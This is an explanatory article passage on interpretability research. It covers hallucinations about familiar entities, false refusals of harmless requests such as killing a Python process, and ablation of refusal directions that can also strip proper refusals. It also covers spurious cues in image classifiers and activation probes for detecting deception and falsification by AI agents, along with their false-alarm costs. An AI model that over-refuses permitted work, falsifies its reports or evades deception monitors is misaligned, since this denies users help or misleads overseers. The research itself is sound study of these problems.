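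### Familiar subjects and undetected errors

If familiarity switches off refusals, the model's internal activity should be much the same for errors about familiar subjects as for correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*. They gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Some wrong answers depended on what the model had learned about the subject, as "Chicago" would, since Obama has other links to that city. Others, such as "Tokyo", did not depend on that knowledge.

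The unconnected errors were mostly about obscure subjects. In LLaMA, they made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects (by Wikipedia page views), while connected errors made up 1%. Connected errors rose to 14% of answers about the most popular subjects.

Cheang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token to tell correct answers from errors. In LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.93 for unconnected errors but only 0.69 for connected ones. They also fine-tuned the model to refuse when it would otherwise make an unconnected error, while leaving correct answers unchanged, and tested it on new questions:

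| What the original model would have answered | Refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| An unconnected error | 82% |
| A connected error | 28% |
| The correct answer | 29.5% |

The fine-tuned model refused to answer about as often when it would have been right as when it would have made a connected error. It had learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which helps little with questions about familiar ones, like the question about Karpathy.

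Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge and do not encode truth. The first claim has good support, but the second goes further than the results. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about which familiar answers are wrong. The researchers also grouped errors by how much they depended on the model's representation of the subject. Correct answers depend on that representation too, so the grouping itself creates some of the similarity between correct answers and the errors that depend on it.

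### Wrong answers when the right one is available

A familiarity misfire explains why a model answers when it should refuse. It doesn't explain why a model that has the right answer gives a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases in nine instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow requests. They collected the tokens that could begin the correct answer or one of its accepted variants, and added up the model's probabilities for them:

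$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid \text{question}).$$

Here $S$ is the set of these first tokens. If $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2 but the answer was wrong, the researchers called it a commitment failure. These failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, with higher shares in larger models:

| Model | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token, share of wrong answers |
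|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% |

In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13, but gave "Mos", the start of a competing answer, 0.31. The correct answer's tokens had a higher total probability, but the model outputs the most probable token, so it produced "Mos". Yeom and colleagues found that this splitting was most common in small models. In large instruction-tuned models, the correct answer's probability was usually concentrated on one token, but the wrong token was more probable. They attribute this to instruction tuning, because the winning wrong token became more probable with size in the tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in the base models.

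About 80% of the commitment failures began with a correct token and then went wrong. For example, the model might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" then counts as support for the correct answer, although most of it may come from "Adam Levine". The 16% to 47% therefore measures probability on the first token of the correct answer, which is weaker evidence that the model had the whole answer. The researchers also marked an answer as wrong if it contained none of the listed names, so a correct answer worded differently could count as a commitment failure.

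The clearer cases are answers that were wrong from the first token, which make up 2.9% to 10.2% of the errors. A familiarity misfire doesn't obviously explain them. If the model has the right answer, its "known answer" features should fire and its refusal should switch off. The error comes afterwards, when the model chooses between answers.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) also place the error in the choice of answer. In *HalluSAE*, they argue that a few SAE features in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B drive most hallucinations, but when Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened on such features, they corrected almost no wrong answers.

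### Whether newer models refuse by default

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the known-entity experiments in a newer model. The closest follow-up, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), looks for directions that control refusal rather than features that recognise names. It tests Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended.

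The model refused 147 of the questions, all of them about the later events. On the 296 questions about earlier facts, it gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. Nearly all the questions about later events named a year, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than the unfamiliarity of the facts. This model answers by default, which is the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it can invent a fact without any feature switching off a refusal.

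Steering supported the idea that the decision to answer is separate from the knowledge behind the answer. When Kazei pushed the activations away from refusal, most refusals became invented answers, but correct answers stayed correct. Pushing towards refusal could make every response open like a refusal, usually with the word "As", but only about a third became refusals. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced the same proportion of refusals. Experiments that score only the first word can therefore greatly overstate how well a direction controls refusal. A search of the model's SAE features found none specific to invented answers.

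Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten newer open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the score of the most probable token that begins a refusal from the score of the most probable other token. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

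On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Components in earlier layers built up the preference for answering, and those that favoured refusal acted later, often too weakly to reverse it. Their weakness may not be the whole problem, because amplifying the components that favoured refusal, even by a factor of 1,000, barely reduced how many unanswerable questions the models leaned towards answering.

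Many of these questions have little to do with familiarity. Some have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the information needed to answer them. A model could recognise every name in such a passage and still have no basis for an answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether known-entity features were active, so their 27% can't be used to estimate how often those features misfire.

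### The share of invented answers that misfires explain

Nobody has measured what share of invented answers comes from known-entity features firing when the model doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues trace one naturally occurring case, and steering experiments can't show how often the features misfire without intervention.

The other percentages don't supply the missing figure. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, connected errors, the kind most like the one about Karpathy, made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. But the models were completing sentences, a format in which Claude 3.5 Haiku also named a sport for Batkin without any sign of refusing, so there may have been no default refusal to switch off. Subtracting the commitment failures (16% to 47%) from the total would not work either, because the remaining errors could have many causes.

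To measure directly what share of invented answers this misfire causes, researchers could take a random sample of invented answers from a model that refuses by default. They would count how many involve a named entity and an active known-entity feature, then lower the feature to its usual level for unfamiliar names and count the refusals. Suppose 250 of 1,000 invented answers met both conditions, and lowering the feature turned 100 of them into refusals. If changing random features by the same amount produced 30 refusals, the misfire would account for about 70 answers, or 7% of the sample. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

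The researchers would also have to suppress the feature on questions that the model answers correctly. If this eliminated many correct answers, the feature would be tracking something the model uses to answer correctly, and suppressing it would replace invented answers with needless refusals.

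## False refusals, misread images and false alarms

Most misfires have no effect outside the network, because they are weak, other signals outweigh them, or nothing uses the result. A misfire does harm when it is strong enough to cross a threshold, no later layer cancels it, and the model, a program or a person then acts on it. This happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write. It also happens when language models refuse harmless requests and when image classifiers report objects that aren't in the picture. Monitors that read a model's activations for signs of deception are more vulnerable to misfires, because later layers can't cancel a signal the monitor has already read.

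### How a harmless request sets off a refusal

Chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones. A common example is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that this request contains the word "kill" and the phrase "how to kill a python". Strengthening a model's safety training to catch more of the dangerous requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this.

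SAE features suggest how a single word could have this effect. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features for harmful content in Gemma and Llama models that influence refusal features downstream. Some respond to individual words. For example, a feature for risky behaviour fires on "overdosing". If a similar feature fired on "kill" in a harmless question about software, it would fit the label "violent word", but it would be misfiring given its role in helping to trigger refusals.

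The error can also arise after the model has represented the request correctly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models receive each request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of the request and again at the last of the fixed tokens. At each position, they calculated

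$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for requests of that kind. A positive score means that the activations are more like those for a harmful request that the model refused.

When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, the average score at the end of the request was mostly negative, meaning that the models' activations had marked the request as harmless. A few tokens later the score was positive, meaning that the refusal signal had appeared anyway, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

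Steering supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Qwen2 began to answer "Certainly" for harmless requests when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

There are exceptions to these averages. The researchers classified each wrongly refused request as harmful or harmless from the score at the end of the request, averaged over all layers. The classification was correct for 100% of these requests in Llama 2, 91.6% in Qwen2 and 78.5% in Llama 3. So in about a fifth of Llama 3's false refusals, the model had already represented the request as harmful, while in the rest the mistake came later.

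In these later mistakes, the refusal signal is strong at the position from which the model writes its first word. The correct information is available a few tokens earlier, but the model doesn't use it to cancel the signal, so it refuses.

### Harmless wording that training ties to refusal

Safety training can link refusal to the harmless parts of a dangerous request. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from requests in a safety training set. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help retrieving them from it legally.

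They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, to refuse the original requests. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When 80% of the weight in the loss went to ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71%, along with 45% of looser rewrites that kept less of the original content. The model had learned a shortcut from the safety data, where requests that mentioned a filing cabinet, for example, always came with a refusal.

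The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests that contain the same cues. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such requests with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general training set:

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With ordinary requests | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
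| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, but the model stopped refusing some harmful requests and still refused most of the harmless ones that looked harmful. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems would be useless as a product, so these results illustrate how false refusals can arise, but not how common they are in practice. The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that can misclassify unusual answers.

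Another approach is to change the answers in the safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that examples explaining why a request is dangerous, without explicitly refusing it, reduced false refusals while preserving safety. With such examples in its prompt, a model explained how to kill a Python process. Examples with an explicit refusal led to refusals of harmless questions.

### Removing the refusal signal

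Researchers can also reduce false refusals without retraining by ablating a direction in the model's activations. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) obtained one direction, $v$, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They obtained another, $w$, by replacing the harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful.

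The two directions overlap, so removing $w$ also damages proper refusals. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the shared part first:

$$w' = w - (v \cdot w)\,v,$$

with $v$ scaled to length one. The new direction is at right angles to $v$, so ablating it leaves the component along $v$ unchanged. The main results were much better:

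| Model | Harmless lookalikes answered, before and after | Harmful requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8%, 65.6% | 1.6%, 5.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7%, 30.5% | 2.3%, 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3%, 47.6% | 3.1%, 6.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.9%, 74.2% | 3.2%, 2.3% |

Before the change, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, saying it could not encourage violence. Afterwards, it told the user to find the switch. The test included only 128 harmful requests, so most of the changes in the last column reflect a few answers each. The harmless requests came from the same collection that Wang and colleagues had used to find the direction. On another collection, OKTest, Llama 2 7B improved only from 59% to 65%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 96% to 95%.

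In other experiments, reducing false refusals caused a much larger loss of proper refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks, such as translation, with sensitive text to work on. Ablating a single refusal direction for all tasks reduced false refusals from 55% to 25%, but proper refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. Using separate directions for different tasks eliminated the false refusals, but proper refusals still fell from 65% to 30%.

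The separate directions do less damage than the single one, as Maskey and colleagues emphasise, but a model that loses more than half of its proper refusals is hardly safe to release. The sample contained only 48 false refusals, and some of these are debatable. One task was to translate a question about how to make chlorine gas at home. Maskey and colleagues count any refusal to translate as an error, but a developer might want the model to be cautious.

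Proper and false refusals may be hard to separate because they use many of the same features. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) identified 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, impossible tasks and harmless requests. Many of the directions were quite different, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But SAEs showed that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, along with others that affected the style of the refusal.

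The researchers tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Adding the main safety direction to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse all 200, and the other ten directions had nearly the same effect. Because the model refused almost everything at these strengths, the test could show little difference between directions. However, Joad and colleagues report that proper and false refusals also rose together at lower strengths.

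### A bird feeder without a hummingbird

Background features can cause similar errors in image classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched for such features in classifiers trained on ImageNet. They called a feature harmful if it was enough to make the classifier predict an object that wasn't in the picture.

They started with an adversarially trained classifier and the 2,048 activations just before its output. The score for a class is the sum of these activations, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. For each class, the researchers looked for patterns in how the weighted activations varied between its training photographs, using a standard method called principal component analysis. This let them write the score of image $x$ for class $k$ as

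$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

where $c_k$ is a constant and $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of pattern $l$.

One pattern for "hummingbird" was a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds. To see what each pattern represented, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it to increase $\alpha_l$. They showed a person the resulting images and the training photographs in which the pattern was strongest. If these consistently showed something other than the object, the person marked the pattern as spurious. The work took about 13 hours for all the classes, and a second person checked the results. The two people agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

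Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the class. They ranked 9 million web images from OpenImages by the strength of the feature and examined the top results. Four classifiers labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas, so the errors weren't specific to the classifier used in the search. Unaltered photographs are better evidence than the images used in much earlier work, which often had parts covered up or noise added, because those changes can create artificial cues.

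Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the classifiers still labeled the images "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The feeder raised the "hummingbird" score more than the bee raised the "bee" score, and because these features come just before the output, no later layer could correct the error. A program that counted hummingbirds from these labels would count birds that weren't there. The feature detects feeders correctly, so this is a shortcut, like labeling an empty meadow "cow".

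Brandon Carter and colleagues had already found in 2021 that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of the image missing, according to MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*. The remaining pixels, often at the borders, were meaningless to people.

#### Reducing the effect of the background

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. They measured how often a classifier gave a class a higher probability for a real photograph of that class than for one with only the spurious feature, with a score of 1 meaning always. An adversarially trained classifier scored 0.630. Removing the positive contributions of the known spurious features from its class scores raised this to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 57.4% to 56.8%.

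Larger training sets also helped. The classifier ViT-B scored 0.850 when trained on the standard ImageNet classes, and 0.917 when first trained on a version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version includes some of the confusing objects, such as bird feeders, as separate classes. None of the models tested reached 1. The researchers had selected photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so these scores don't measure how often the error occurs on ordinary photographs.

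### Spurious cues in vision-language models

Newer vision-language models learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. They have more varied training data than ImageNet classifiers and don't need to choose from a fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that they can still learn spurious correlations.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested several such models on the 100 classes from Neuhaus and colleagues. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible cues for each class, and the researchers measured how much more often a model recognised the object when a cue was present. For the tench, a freshwater fish, both models had their largest gap with reeds, at 22.0 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini. For the American alligator, Llama 3.2 had a gap of 24.7 points with lily pads, and GPT-4o mini had a gap of 17.3 points with water.

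These gaps show that the models miss objects more often without the usual surroundings. They don't show whether a model will report a tench in a photograph of reeds alone. *SpurLens* tests that separately, using photographs from other classes. Each gap is the largest of 32 for its class and model, so chance makes it look bigger than it is. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may depend less on such cues.

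Spurious cues are common in the data. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) found at least one spurious attribute, such as snow behind a polar bear, in 62.5% of ImageNet images. In a test on images without these cues, vision-language models were more accurate when the researchers removed spurious attributes from the pool of descriptions the models used.

### Monitors that mistake honesty for deception

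Some researchers train linear probes on a model's activations to detect deception. If a probe misfires on an honest conversation, a reviewer may waste time on it, or a developer may wrongly conclude that the model is dishonest. If a probe for whether a model is aware of being tested gives a false alarm, researchers might discard a valid safety test.

The probe raises an alarm whenever its reading crosses the threshold, even if the rest of the model overrides the signal and the output is honest. Only a check outside the network, such as a person reading the conversation, can correct this mistake. The error may also come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe can learn irrelevant cues from its own training data.

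Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that earlier deception probes picked up spurious correlations and flagged honest responses as deceptive, even in simple settings. They improved the average AUROC by 0.032 with a single probe for all kinds of deception, and by 0.108 when they matched probes to particular kinds. They chose the matching probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer could get close to that limit by knowing in advance which kind of deception to look for.

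A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification. When the threshold was tightened to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

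The researchers ran Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to GLM's activations, not Gemini's. The results show that GLM's activations contain information about falsification in a text, which is useful for a monitor, but they can't show what was happening inside Gemini when it wrote the text.

#### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose that a company monitors a million conversations and that 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, contain falsification. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each conversation has one turn that the probe checks:

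| Monitor | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept* probe, 2% false-positive rate | 57 | about 20,000 | 1 in 353 |
| *AgentDecept* probe, 1% false-positive rate | 19 | about 10,000 | 1 in 530 |
| Hypothetical perfect detection, 1% false-positive rate | 100 | about 10,000 | 1 in 101 |

If reviewing an alarm takes five minutes, the monitor with the 2% rate requires about 1,700 hours of review to find 57 cases, and it misses the other 43. The stricter threshold halves the work but catches two-thirds fewer real cases, so a smaller share of its alarms are correct.

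Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm because each turn is another chance for one. If a conversation has ten turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The company would have false alarms in about 183,000 honest conversations. The errors might cluster in the same conversations, which would lower this number.

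Newer probes detect more deception at the same false-positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared its probes with monitors such as Kimi K3, a language model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the largest models tested, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the bad behaviour began. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. But as the table shows, even a probe that caught every real case would raise about 100 false alarms for each one.

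For half of the alarms to be correct while the monitor still catches 57 cases, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 17,500 conversations. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take more than 50,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. Those conversations would also need to resemble the ones the company monitors. A probe tested on routine office tasks might behave differently when a user asks for a short story about a con artist.
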